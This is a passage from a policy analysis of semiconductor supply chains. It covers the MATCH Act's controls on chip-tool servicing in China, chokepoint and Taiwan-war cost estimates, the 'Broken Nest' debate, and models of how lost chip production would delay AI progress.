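| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licenses to service tools at covered fabs | Required, and refused as a policy | Required, with no policy of refusal |
| Exports of parts and tools to covered fabs from allies that don't comply | Prohibited | Prohibited |
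| Chinese chipmakers covered by name or by reference to earlier law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Other advanced fabs and toolmakers in China | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The House substitute weakens the original ban less than it seems to. It no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, but it would still cover any of their fabs that make advanced chips. It would let engineers apply for licenses to repair machines, but would still ban exports of the parts. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported the looser rule on service licenses in April. If parts matter more than labor, the House version keeps the more damaging half of the original ban.

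### Objections from allies and from China

The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that measures reaching beyond a country's borders are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). On November 30 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls together. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports these objections approvingly, but its quotations match those in the European press.

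The Dutch also have money at stake. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+. That is close to all of its sales in China, which made up nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and are forecast to make up about a fifth in 2026. Those shares of ASML's 2025 sales would be 6.5 billion to about 10 billion euros. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since the bill exempts foreign-owned fabs and the House version allows some servicing.

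ChinaTalk writes that servicing in China brings some allied toolmakers as much as 25 percent of their income. That can't be right for ASML, because maintenance and upgrades for all its customers made up only a quarter of its sales in 2025. If China accounts for 30 percent of that business, servicing there brings in about 2.5 billion euros, or about 8 percent of sales.

Roger Dassen, finance chief of ASML, which would lose money under the bill, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. But China was already spending heavily on its own tools, so the bill may not speed that work up much. ChinaTalk's analyst also considers the argument weak.

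In July Beijing objected to the plan to attach the MATCH Act and two related bills to America's annual defense bill, saying the chip curbs threaten global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In April China's State Council had issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Toolmakers could therefore face penalties from Washington if they service a Chinese fab and from Beijing if they refuse.

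ChinaTalk compares the dispute to one in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the profits of a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also accepted American jurisdiction when it helped to stop smuggling.

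### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. By July, the Senate's defense bill was due to include the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed.

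Five days later, passage of the MATCH Act looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said Congress might have to postpone it until 2027 to amend it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to argue against it. The bill is not yet law, and it is unclear whether the final text would follow the House's softer position on servicing.

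### Whether unserviced tools would fail within a year

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the foreign tools in China's advanced fabs to stop working within a year of losing service. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China would probably be unable to make its own chips for years.

The one-year estimate depends on assumptions about how long parts last and how many spares the fab has. Suppose a machine can't run without a certain part, the part lasts *L* years, and the fab has enough spares for *S* years of normal use. Suppose also that the parts now in the machines are of evenly spread ages and nobody will sell the fab more. All the machines run until the spares are gone, then stop one by one, the last at *S* + *L* years. With a part that lasts a year and no spares, half the machines are down after six months and all of them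 after twelve. With two years of spares, the first machine stops after two years and the last after three.

Everything fails within a year only if some essential part wears out that fast, the fab has almost no spares, and no other supplier can supply a replacement.

Chinese fabs have had plenty of time to stock up. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the 150-day version would take full effect at the end of May 2027, almost 14 months after Baumgartner introduced it. The House committee's 240 days would run to late August. Both House texts let officials extend the deadline only if they report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Chinese buyers also rushed to beat a ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. China took 49 percent of ASML's sales of new machines in each of the first two quarters of 2024, after the Dutch had begun to tighten their rules.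 But a fab can't know exactly which parts will fail, and some parts don't keep well in storage.

Third-party repair would also help Chinese fabs keep their machines running. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers for China locally, and many work for Chinese subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these people to stay and look after the same machines for higher pay. Unauthorized vendors already sell copies of many parts. It is less clear whether the makers of original parts would also have to stop supplying China. For example, ASML usually gets the lasers in its DUV machines from its subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. Whether Gigaphoton had to stop would depend on Japan's rules and on how strictly Washington enforced its own.

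Russia's airlines are a useful comparison because they kept flying after Western sanctions cut off parts and servicing for their Airbus and Boeing aircraft in early 2022. Some observers had expected most of the fleet to be grounded within a year or so. The airlines carried about 95 million passengers in 2022 and nearly 112 million in 2024, helped by parts bought through other countries or stripped from other aircraft. However, airliners are common all over the world, so their parts are much easier to find than those of a lithography machine. A fab also needs much finer tolerances than an airline does, and a badly repaired tool might run but ruin wafers.

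How well Chinese tools can replace foreign ones varies by type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although Chinese companies could not replace all the Tokyo Electron machines quickly. Chinese companies are much further behind in lithography. SMEE is China's leading lithography company, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any chipmaker uses its best DUV machine in production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but the machine had not yet made working chips.

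A general failure within a year is therefore unlikely, and a slower decline that begins with lithography is much more plausible. Because each layer of a chip needs lithography, a fab with perfect etching tools but half its scanners could make only about half as many wafers. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Spares, copied parts and hired engineers would probably postpone that by a year or more, but nobody has published the data on stocks or failure rates needed for a firmer date.

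### A risk for the owner and a lever for the government

A fab's owner has to trust its toolmakers with its most valuable machines. Part of the risk is carelessness, as when a supplier's machine brought a virus into TSMC in 2018. A larger risk is that a dispute between governments could cut off service through no fault of the owner. In October 2022, KLA was preparing to stop servicing a plant in China owned by SK Hynix, a South Korean company, until the US government gave SK Hynix a one-year exemption. If the reported remote shut-off exists, TSMC also depends on ASML to decide correctly when to use it and to keep everyone else from using it.

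The same dependence gives the toolmaker's government unusually convenient leverage. Officials can withdraw service from one company or a whole country, and restore it in return for concessions. The House substitute would work similarly for allies. American officials could lift the controls on a country that adopted matching rules, and reimpose them within 60 days if it weakened those rules. Part of the Dutch complaint is that the bill would give Washington leverage that should be the Dutch government's.

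Export licensing, however, acts slowly and gives the other side time to prepare. It also gets weaker with use, because each withdrawal of parts or service gives fabs another reason to hoard parts, train their own technicians and look for other suppliers. The same precautions would help TSMC recover from an earthquake or sabotage. If ASML made its machines easier for customers to repair, TSMC would be safer, but Western governments would lose some leverage over SMIC.

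## Studies of supply concentration and of a war over Taiwan

Tool servicing is one of many areas where chipmakers rely on a handful of companies. Researchers have mapped these dependencies, mostly by measuring market shares, and economists have used the shares to estimate how much the world would lose in a war over Taiwan.

### How researchers find chokepoints

To find chokepoints, researchers split chipmaking into steps and measure, for each step, what share of world supply comes from one company or region, how many suppliers there are, and how long they would take to replace. Most studies rely on the shares because they are the easiest to obtain.

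BCG and SIA (2021), a consulting firm and the American chip industry's trade association, set the pattern for later studies. They found more than 50 activities in which a single region had about 65 percent or more of world supply. They assigned fabs and packaging plants to the region where they stand, but toolmakers and design companies to the region of their headquarters. The first method suits risks such as earthquakes, which affect a factory where it stands, and the second suits risks such as export bans, which work through the government that has authority over the company.

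They also estimated that if Taiwan's foundries were lost for good, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to build the same capacity. SIA's members stood to gain from subsidies for new fabs, which Congress approved the following year, but the three-year estimate is not obviously exaggerated.

*Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, written in 2023 by Akhil Thadani and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pays more attention to the number of suppliers. Samsung paid for the study. More than 20 major companies made silicon wafers in 1990, but by 2020 five companies had about 95 percent of the market. Three companies sold about 70 percent of chip-design software. The study lists 1,470 fabs worldwide, but Thadani and Allen warn that the number of fabs in a country is a poor measure of its capacity, because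 a small, old plant counts the same as a 3-nanometer fab.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures concentration with an index from antitrust law. The index adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000. A market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Design software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100, which is the square of TSMC's share of roughly 90 percent.

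This index measures concentration by company, so it can miss suppliers that share a location. Based on Counterpoint's market shares for the second quarter of 2026, HBM scores about 3,900. If SK Hynix and Samsung count as one supplier because both are South Korean, the score rises to about 7,200. A war in Korea would threaten both companies, while a cyberattack on one would probably leave the other working.

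The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* found that critical inputs come from a few regions and advised governments to diversify and share information. A briefing covered by the trade site Evertiq (2025) reported that an average of 25 countries are directly involved in making a chip, and concluded that it is practically impossible for one country to move the whole supply chain within its borders. Less well-known inputs can matter too. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* describes an online map that highlights inputs only a few countries supply, many of them controlled by the United States and its allies.

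These maps show where supply is concentrated but not what a government should fix first. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), from a European industry alliance that has tried to fill that gap, describes a chart that plots each risk by estimated impact in millions of euros and by the resources needed to deal with it. A production step in which one supplier or country has a 90 percent share could rank low on this chart if a few months' stock would solve the problem.

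### Three figures for Taiwan

The best-known number in this literature is Taiwan's 92 percent share of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometers, with South Korea holding the other 8 percent. Tom's Hardware quoted the 92 percent figure from the 2021 study, and *Artificial Intelligence* still used it in July 2026, citing another paper from 2021.

The 92 percent figure for Taiwan's share is out of date. BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) put Taiwan at 69 percent and South Korea at 31 percent in 2022. Bloomberg Economics now uses 62 percent for Taiwan, based on capacity in 2024. The category of chips it covers was new and small when the first figure was calculated, so Samsung's expansion could change the shares quickly. The difference matters for any estimate of damage, because a 62 percent share leaves 38 percent of supply outside Taiwan, almost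 five times the 8 percent that a 92 percent share leaves.

For AI chips, however, 62 percent is too low, because the category includes older 7-nanometer lines and Samsung's phone processors, while TSMC makes most AI chips on newer processes. The 90 percent share of packaging is a better guide to how much the AI industry depends on Taiwan.

Competitors have found it hard to catch up with TSMC. According to *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study, contract chipmaking takes so much capital that it deters companies that want quick returns. TSMC also had help from Taiwan's government and served many customers instead of competing with them.

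### Why a market share is not a loss

If a region with 62 percent of supply stops producing, the world loses less than 62 percent of its chips that month, because buyers hold stocks and other producers can increase output. Suppose the region's share is *s*, deliveries stop for *D* months, buyers' stocks equal *I* months of the world's normal use, and other producers can add a fraction *e* of normal world supply. The shortfall, in months of world supply, is then (*s* − *e*) × *D* − *I*.

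Suppose *s* is 62 percent, and assume for illustration that other producers can add 4 percent and that buyers hold one month of stock. A one-month interruption then causes no shortfall, and a twelve-month interruption causes a shortfall of about six months of supply. If the one-month interruption also ruins the wafers in production, which take about three months to replace, deliveries stop for four months and the shortfall is 1.3 months of supply. The share is the same in all three cases, so the length of the interruption and the size of the stocks matter at least as much as the share.

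Several real shortages were milder than suppliers' market shares suggested. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used. Japanese companies supplied 70 percent of one and 90 percent of the other two. According to BCG and SIA, South Korea bought about $400 million of these chemicals a year from Japan and exported $80 billion of chips that depended on them. They put the ratio at 250, although their own figures give 200. Either ratio overstates the disruption, since Japan kept approving licenses and Korean fabs kept running.

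Ukraine is a harder test because the supply did stop. In March 2022 Reuters reported that two Ukrainian companies, which made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, had closed because of the Russian invasion. Neon prices soared, but chipmakers kept producing by using stocks and gas from other suppliers. They also kept producing through the helium shock of 2026.

Finished chips are harder to substitute than gases. To move a processor from TSMC to Samsung, a company's engineers have to adapt the circuits to Samsung's process, make test chips and prove that they work, which usually takes a year or more. For AI chips, *e* is therefore close to zero at first, even if Samsung has idle machines. Substitution is harder still because fabs outside Taiwan also use Taiwanese materials and packaging.

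One missing cheap part can hold up a far more valuable product, as carmakers learned after the Renesas fire. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) argues that most economic models estimate the long-run effects of a disruption, after companies have adjusted, and leave out the constraints that matter in the first months. Chipmaking contributes only 0.3 percent of American GDP, but the Commerce Department estimated that the 2021 chip shortage cut GDP by $240 billion, or about 1 percent.

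Governments would also decide who got the remaining chips. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which officials imagined that Taiwan's chip exports had halved. The Europeans thought their economies would cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support. A 50 percent drop in exports could cut off some buyers entirely while others lost nothing. The exercise does not commit any government, but it shows that Europe cannot assume it would get a proportional share.

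### What a war or a blockade would cost

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of a Taiwan crisis comes from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, reproduced in Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global GDP. The model combines the damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets.

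The model treats chips as what supply-chain experts call a "golden screw," a small component without which production stops. It assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with the supply of chips. Losing Taiwan alone would remove 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. In a war, the model also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips. Outside China, production then falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and by 65 percent in other chip-using industries.

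The trade part assumes that the United States and China stop trading altogether and that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. The model assumes the disruption lasts a year, although Bloomberg's analysts think a few months of fighting is more plausible. The one-year assumption probably overstates the shipping losses, but it is more reasonable for chips because damaged fabs would take much longer than the war to recover.

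The $10.6 trillion figure is a poor estimate of what sabotage would cost. Less than half of it comes directly from missing chips. Industries that use chips as inputs produce 5.3 percent of the world's value added, so a 75 percent cut in all of them would remove 4 percent of world GDP. The rest comes from knock-on losses in other industries, disrupted trade and a market crash. Sabotage that stopped Taiwan's fabs without a war would cause some of that further damage, but it would not by itself end trade between China and the United States.

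Bloomberg's older estimates show how much the results depend on the model.

| Estimate by Bloomberg Economics | Scenario | World GDP | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (dated) | Blockade for a year | −5% | −12.2% | −8.9% | −3.3% |
| January 2024 (dated) | War | −10.2% | −40% | −16.7% | −6.7% |
| February 2026 | War | −9.6% | −40% (assumed) | −11% | −6.6% |
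| June 2026 | War | More than −8% | — | About −7% | About −7% |

The blockade figures come from The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The world loses all of Taiwan's chips in either case, but a blockade costs less than a war because the other shocks are smaller. The June figures come from Leonard, who reports that the European Union would lose about $2 trillion and that Germany's economy would shrink by about 14 percent, roughly twice as much as America's or China's. The estimate for China has more than halved since 2024, while the estimate for America has hardly changed. A change in method may explain part of this, but the February model also assumes that China would keep its own chips at home, which cushions its industry.

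BCG and SIA calculated in 2021 that if Taiwan's foundries stopped producing for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers would lose $490 billion, about 12 times as much. Both figures are badly out of date. TrendForce's figures imply that TSMC alone took in about $39 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as all of Taiwan's foundries earned in a year at the time of the study. The ratio of electronics makers' losses to foundries' losses has probably fallen, because an AI processor accounts for a much larger share of a server's price than a phone chip does of a phone's.

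At the low end, the research firm Rhodium Group put the damage from a conflict at $2 trillion to $3 trillion, according to *Taiwan conflict ‘catastrophic’ for China*, a summary of a German Marshall Fund report. Rhodium's original 2022 work covered a blockade and left out sanctions and most knock-on effects, so it doesn't contradict Bloomberg's figure for a war. At the high end, Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, said a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). Greene is a diplomat whose job includes discouraging such a war, and his comparison adds little to the models' estimates.

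Blocking the Taiwan Strait would also hurt China's economy by disrupting its own trade. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) reports a CSIS finding that 33 percent of China's imports passed through the strait in 2024. Goods that now move by sea between southern and northern China could go by land instead, but land transport costs about three times as much on one route.

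None of these totals is a forecast. Bloomberg's analysts consider a war unlikely for now, though they think the risk is rising. Even a small probability would justify a lot of spending on prevention. If the chance of war were 1 percent a year, for illustration, a $10.6 trillion loss would have an expected cost of $106 billion a year, more than twice the $39 billion that the United States set aside in total for chip-manufacturing grants. But those grants would avert only part of the loss, because new fabs would not restore trade with China.

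### The "Broken Nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed using the threat of economic damage to make Taiwan "unwantable" to China. Taiwan and the United States would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, and would make sure Beijing knew about the plan.

A country can deter an attack by denial, which means persuading the attacker that it will lose, or by punishment, which means persuading it that winning will do it more harm than good. McKinney and Harris thought denial was failing because China could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They preferred a punishment that did not depend on an American threat to fight a nuclear power. China made only about 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so they expected the loss of TSMC to paralyze its high-tech industry in the middle of a war.

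The fabs were only one part of McKinney and Harris's plan, which also included guerrilla resistance, sanctions, threats against chip plants on the mainland and a refuge abroad for Taiwan's chip engineers. They wrote that no single punishment would be enough. They also wanted Washington to promise not to support Taiwanese independence, to make peace more acceptable to Beijing.

McKinney and Harris admitted that the threat would be hard to believe. Destroying the fabs would not stop an invasion that had already begun, and Taiwan's people would suffer much of the harm. A rational government might therefore decide not to carry out the threat, and China would know that. They suggested an automatic mechanism to solve this problem. But a mechanism that nobody can stop in a war is also dangerous in peacetime, when a false alarm could destroy the industry it was supposed to protect.

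The historical precedent for threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs is weaker than it looks. Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War, and Germany did not invade. However, Sweden also sold Germany iron ore for most of the war, which gave Germany less reason to attack. Germany also wanted Sweden mainly for the ore, while China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, so a threat to destroy the fabs would probably deter China less.

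Yadav and Reason made a similar point about China's motives in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. They judged that Beijing would find the threat weak and would care more about its political aims. They added that Taipei might expect little American help if Washington advised it to destroy its fabs. Eric Chan soon told the US Army War College, whose journal published the proposal, that he disagreed with much of it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would help China because Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It recommends a chip embargo instead.

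The newer estimates support another objection to threatening to destroy the fabs. Bloomberg's war scenario already assumes that the world loses all of Taiwan's chips, even though nobody deliberately destroys the fabs. The threat changes China's losses only if China would otherwise get the fabs running again, which Taiwanese officials have long said it could not do without foreign parts and service. The damage would also fall heavily on Taiwan's friends. In the February estimate, South Korea loses 23 percent of GDP and Japan 14.7 percent, compared with 11 percent for China.

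Taiwan's government has rejected the idea of destroying TSMC more than once. Chen Ming-tong dismissed such plans in 2022. In May 2023, Seth Moulton, an American congressman, mentioned a threat to blow up TSMC as one idea in circulation, though he did not endorse it. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities. Taiwan may still have a secret plan, but a secret plan cannot deter anyone, and public denials make the threat less believable.

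McKinney and Harris (2024) returned to the subject in a monograph on how to prevent an invasion. The question has since broadened to whether shared dependence on chips deters war without any threat to the fabs. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that an ASML machine could do more to prevent a war than aircraft carriers. Shared dependence is a more credible deterrent than a promise to destroy one's own fabs because it works without anyone having to carry out a threat. It weakens, though, as China learns to do without Taiwan's chips and other countries build their own fabs.

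### Building fabs elsewhere

In 2022 almost all capacity below 10 nanometers was in Taiwan and South Korea. BCG and SIA forecast in 2024 that by 2032 Taiwan would have 47 percent of this capacity, the United States 28 percent, South Korea 9 percent, Europe 6 percent and Japan 5 percent. The forecast assumed that companies would build what they had announced. Some have since canceled plans and others have expanded them.

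The United States has moved fastest. TSMC began making 4-nanometer chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it produced the first American-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. It has promised to invest a total of $165 billion there. As of January 2026, it planned to start 3-nanometer production in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Intel makes its most advanced chips there, and Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla in Texas.

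TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona when all the planned fabs are finished, which leaves most of the rest in Taiwan. In January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, set a goal of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible the following month.

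South Korea is the only other place with a large leading-edge industry. Samsung began producing 2-nanometer chips there in late 2025, but few designers of AI chips use its most advanced process. South Korea matters more to AI as a supplier of memory chips.

Japan still makes mostly older chips. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes 12- to 28-nanometer chips, mainly for cars and cameras. TSMC said in February 2026 that its second fab there would make 3-nanometer chips. Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027 but has never run a commercial fab.

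Europe is further behind. Intel makes advanced processors in Ireland, but in July 2025 it canceled a large fab in Germany, so the forecast of 6 percent for Europe now looks optimistic. TSMC's joint venture in Germany is due to begin production in late 2027 and will make 12 to 28 nanometer chips for carmakers and industry. No fab in Europe makes a significant share of the world's AI processors.

Advanced packaging has moved out of Taiwan much less than wafer production has, and AI wafers made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first American packaging plant. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects its Arizona plant to start production in early 2028. Until then, making more wafers in the US does little to protect the supply of AI chips against a blockade. If 30 percent of AI wafers came from Arizona but only 10 percent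 of packaging capacity was outside Taiwan, losing Taiwan would cut output to about 10 percent of its previous level.

Packaging capacity is also cheaper to add than fabrication capacity. Amkor plans to spend about $7 billion on its Arizona site, while TSMC estimated that a single 3-nanometer fab costs more than $20 billion, according to CSIS. Customers must still qualify a packaging plant, and its memory must still come from South Korea. More locations would protect chip production against a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but not against the loss of a supplier that every advanced fab shares, such as ASML.

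## Models of how lost chip production would change the AI race

If Taiwan's fabs stopped tomorrow, AI companies would keep every chip in their data centers but lose the new ones they were expecting. The industry relies unusually heavily on new equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so by December about two thirds of it came from chips less than a year old.

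### Installed chips and new production

A short formula gives a rough idea of how far a stoppage would set the industry back. Call the computing power of all installed chips 1, and suppose it doubles every *D* months. After *T* months it would normally reach 2^(*T*/*D*), and new chips would account for everything above 1. If the world loses a share *f* of new production over those months, the stock ends at:

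1 + (1 − *f*) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

If the stock of chips doubles every 10 months, it normally grows from 1 to 2.3 in a year. A stoppage that removes 90 percent of new chips for that year would cut the increase from 1.3 to 0.13, leaving the stock at about 1.13. Normal growth would have reached that level in under two months, so the industry would end the year roughly ten months behind.

Epoch AI most recently estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock of computing power ends up growing at that rate too. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which gives nearly the same doubling time. Growth used to be faster. In *Global AI computing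 capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reported growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

With a nine-month doubling time, the stock in the example ends the year at 1.15 instead of 2.52, and the industry is still ten months behind. Seven months gives almost the same answer. The length of the stoppage and the share of production lost matter much more, as these results for a nine-month doubling time show:

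| Months without normal deliveries | Share of new chips lost | Normal stock at the end | Actual stock at the end | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.26 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.52 | 1.76 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 90% | 2.52 | 1.15 | 10.2 |
| 24 | 50% | 6.35 | 3.67 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 90% | 6.35 | 1.53 | 18.4 |

A 90 percent loss is about right for a stoppage across Taiwan, since TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging and nearly all of it is still on the island. The length that matters is the number of months without deliveries, which is longer than the closure if wafers on the line spoil.

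The delay after production restarts depends on whether the industry kept expanding during the stoppage. If toolmakers kept building machines, chipmakers kept building fabs, and production restarted at the level it would have reached anyway, the ten-month delay would shrink because the missing chips would be a small part of a much larger stock. It would fall to about three months after one year and about one month after two. If the stoppage also halted expansion, and production restarted at its old level, the industry would stay almost a year behind indefinitely. A war that wrecked the fabs would probably be worse than either case, because BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years.

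### What the formula leaves out

Neither the formula nor Epoch AI's count of the stock subtracts chips that wear out. Epoch AI's reason is that growth makes retirements minor, which is reasonable in normal times. With a nine-month doubling time, chips more than four years old provide less than 3 percent of the total. But by the end of a two-year stoppage, chips that provided about 16 percent of the original stock would be more than four years old, with few new ones to replace them. If owners retired all of them, the figure in the last row of the table would fall from 1.53 to about 1.38.

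Owners would probably keep most of those chips running until they broke. Epoch AI cites an estimate that electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. Even a chip that earned a fraction of that would cover its electricity cost, and a shortage would push rents up.

Chips that had left Taiwan before a stoppage would still reach data centers for some weeks or months, so AI developers would feel both the loss and the recovery late. Delivered chips, which Epoch AI tries to count, may then take more time to go online. These delays don't change the size of the loss much, but a government watching only data centers might underestimate it at first.

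The biggest omission is software. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so researchers use a measure called effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that software becomes three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of about 7.6 (2.52 × 3) in a normal year and about 3.5 in a year when 90 percent of new chips are lost. The resulting delay falls from ten months to under five.

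That calculation assumes that researchers would improve software just as fast with fewer chips, which is too optimistic because they need chips to test their ideas. If the shortage cut the year's software gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold (half the progress on a logarithmic scale), the delay would be about eight months. The delay therefore depends a good deal on how much computing power software research needs.

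*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs techniques behind advanced models and estimates how many of them developers could still have discovered under a limit on computing power. A limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half the techniques, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The paper concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

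A chip shortage would have a different effect from a cap on the size of experiments, though. The paper measures how large each experiment had to be, and a company that lost most of its expected chips could still run any one experiment of that size, but would have to run fewer in total. The half of the techniques that a cap would rule out might also include the most important ones. The paper is decent evidence that software research would continue through a chip shortage, but weak evidence about how fast. AI systems also now do some of the research, so a company with fewer chips might have to run fewer of these systems as well as fewer experiments.

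### The July 2026 model of lost compute

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, published in July 2026, models both hardware and software to estimate how much losing computing power would delay either country's progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its main estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. For losses in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every scenario.

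The calculation starts with a target, the effective compute a country would need to reach a milestone such as an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. It takes the growth of world compute from an existing forecast and each country's share mainly from Epoch AI's data on computing clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of world compute. The model cuts this to 9 percent by the time of the loss, on the assumption that tighter controls will partly close off China's imports, smuggling and rented capacity. A separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts computing power into software progress. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target after the loss than it normally would.

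In the model, losing installed chips alone causes little delay, even when a country loses 90 percent of them. If production continues and the stock would normally double every nine months, new chips bring the country back to its starting level in about eight months. One year after the loss, it is about six months behind its normal path, and after two years it is about two months behind. The delay shrinks because each year's new chips add more computing power than all earlier chips combined.

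In the model, the peak delay from losing chip production is nearly ten times as long as the delay from losing installed chips. The delay is shorter late in the race, because by then a country already owns most of the chips it needs. Suppose a milestone is two years away, software improves threefold a year, and 90 percent of chip production stops until somebody reaches the milestone. At the start, the country has 16 percent of the hardware it would normally have had at the milestone, and it arrives about 11 months late. If the milestone is three months away instead, the country already has 79 percent of the hardware and arrives about two months late. Both delays would be longer if a chip shortage slowed software research, but the contrast would remain.

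A chip stoppage is an awkward emergency brake for governments because it works best years in advance, when nobody can be sure that dangerous AI is coming, and works badly once the evidence is strong. The effect is stronger in the AI Futures Project's software model, where software progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the final months of that model, software improves so fast that a missing delivery of chips hardly matters.

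If a country lost installed chips and production together, the delay would shrink less when the loss came later in the race, because a country that has just lost most of its stock badly needs new chips. The longest delays come when the losses of installed chips continue month after month. The loss of fabs then cuts off most new chips, and the continuing losses remove most of the few that still arrive. Even then, AI progress in the model is delayed rather than permanently halted, because software keeps improving on whatever hardware survives.

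### Pooling the surviving chips

In one version of the model, the government responds to the loss by giving its leading AI company 90 percent of the country's surviving chips and 90 percent of all later ones, and the company uses them all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both installed chips and chip production. If only production is lost, the leading project can end up further along than it would have been with no loss.

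It works because no company controls more than a minority of its country's chips today. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even Google, the largest holder, has only about a quarter of it. The laboratories also use much of their share to serve customers, and the July model assumes 37 percent for the leading company.

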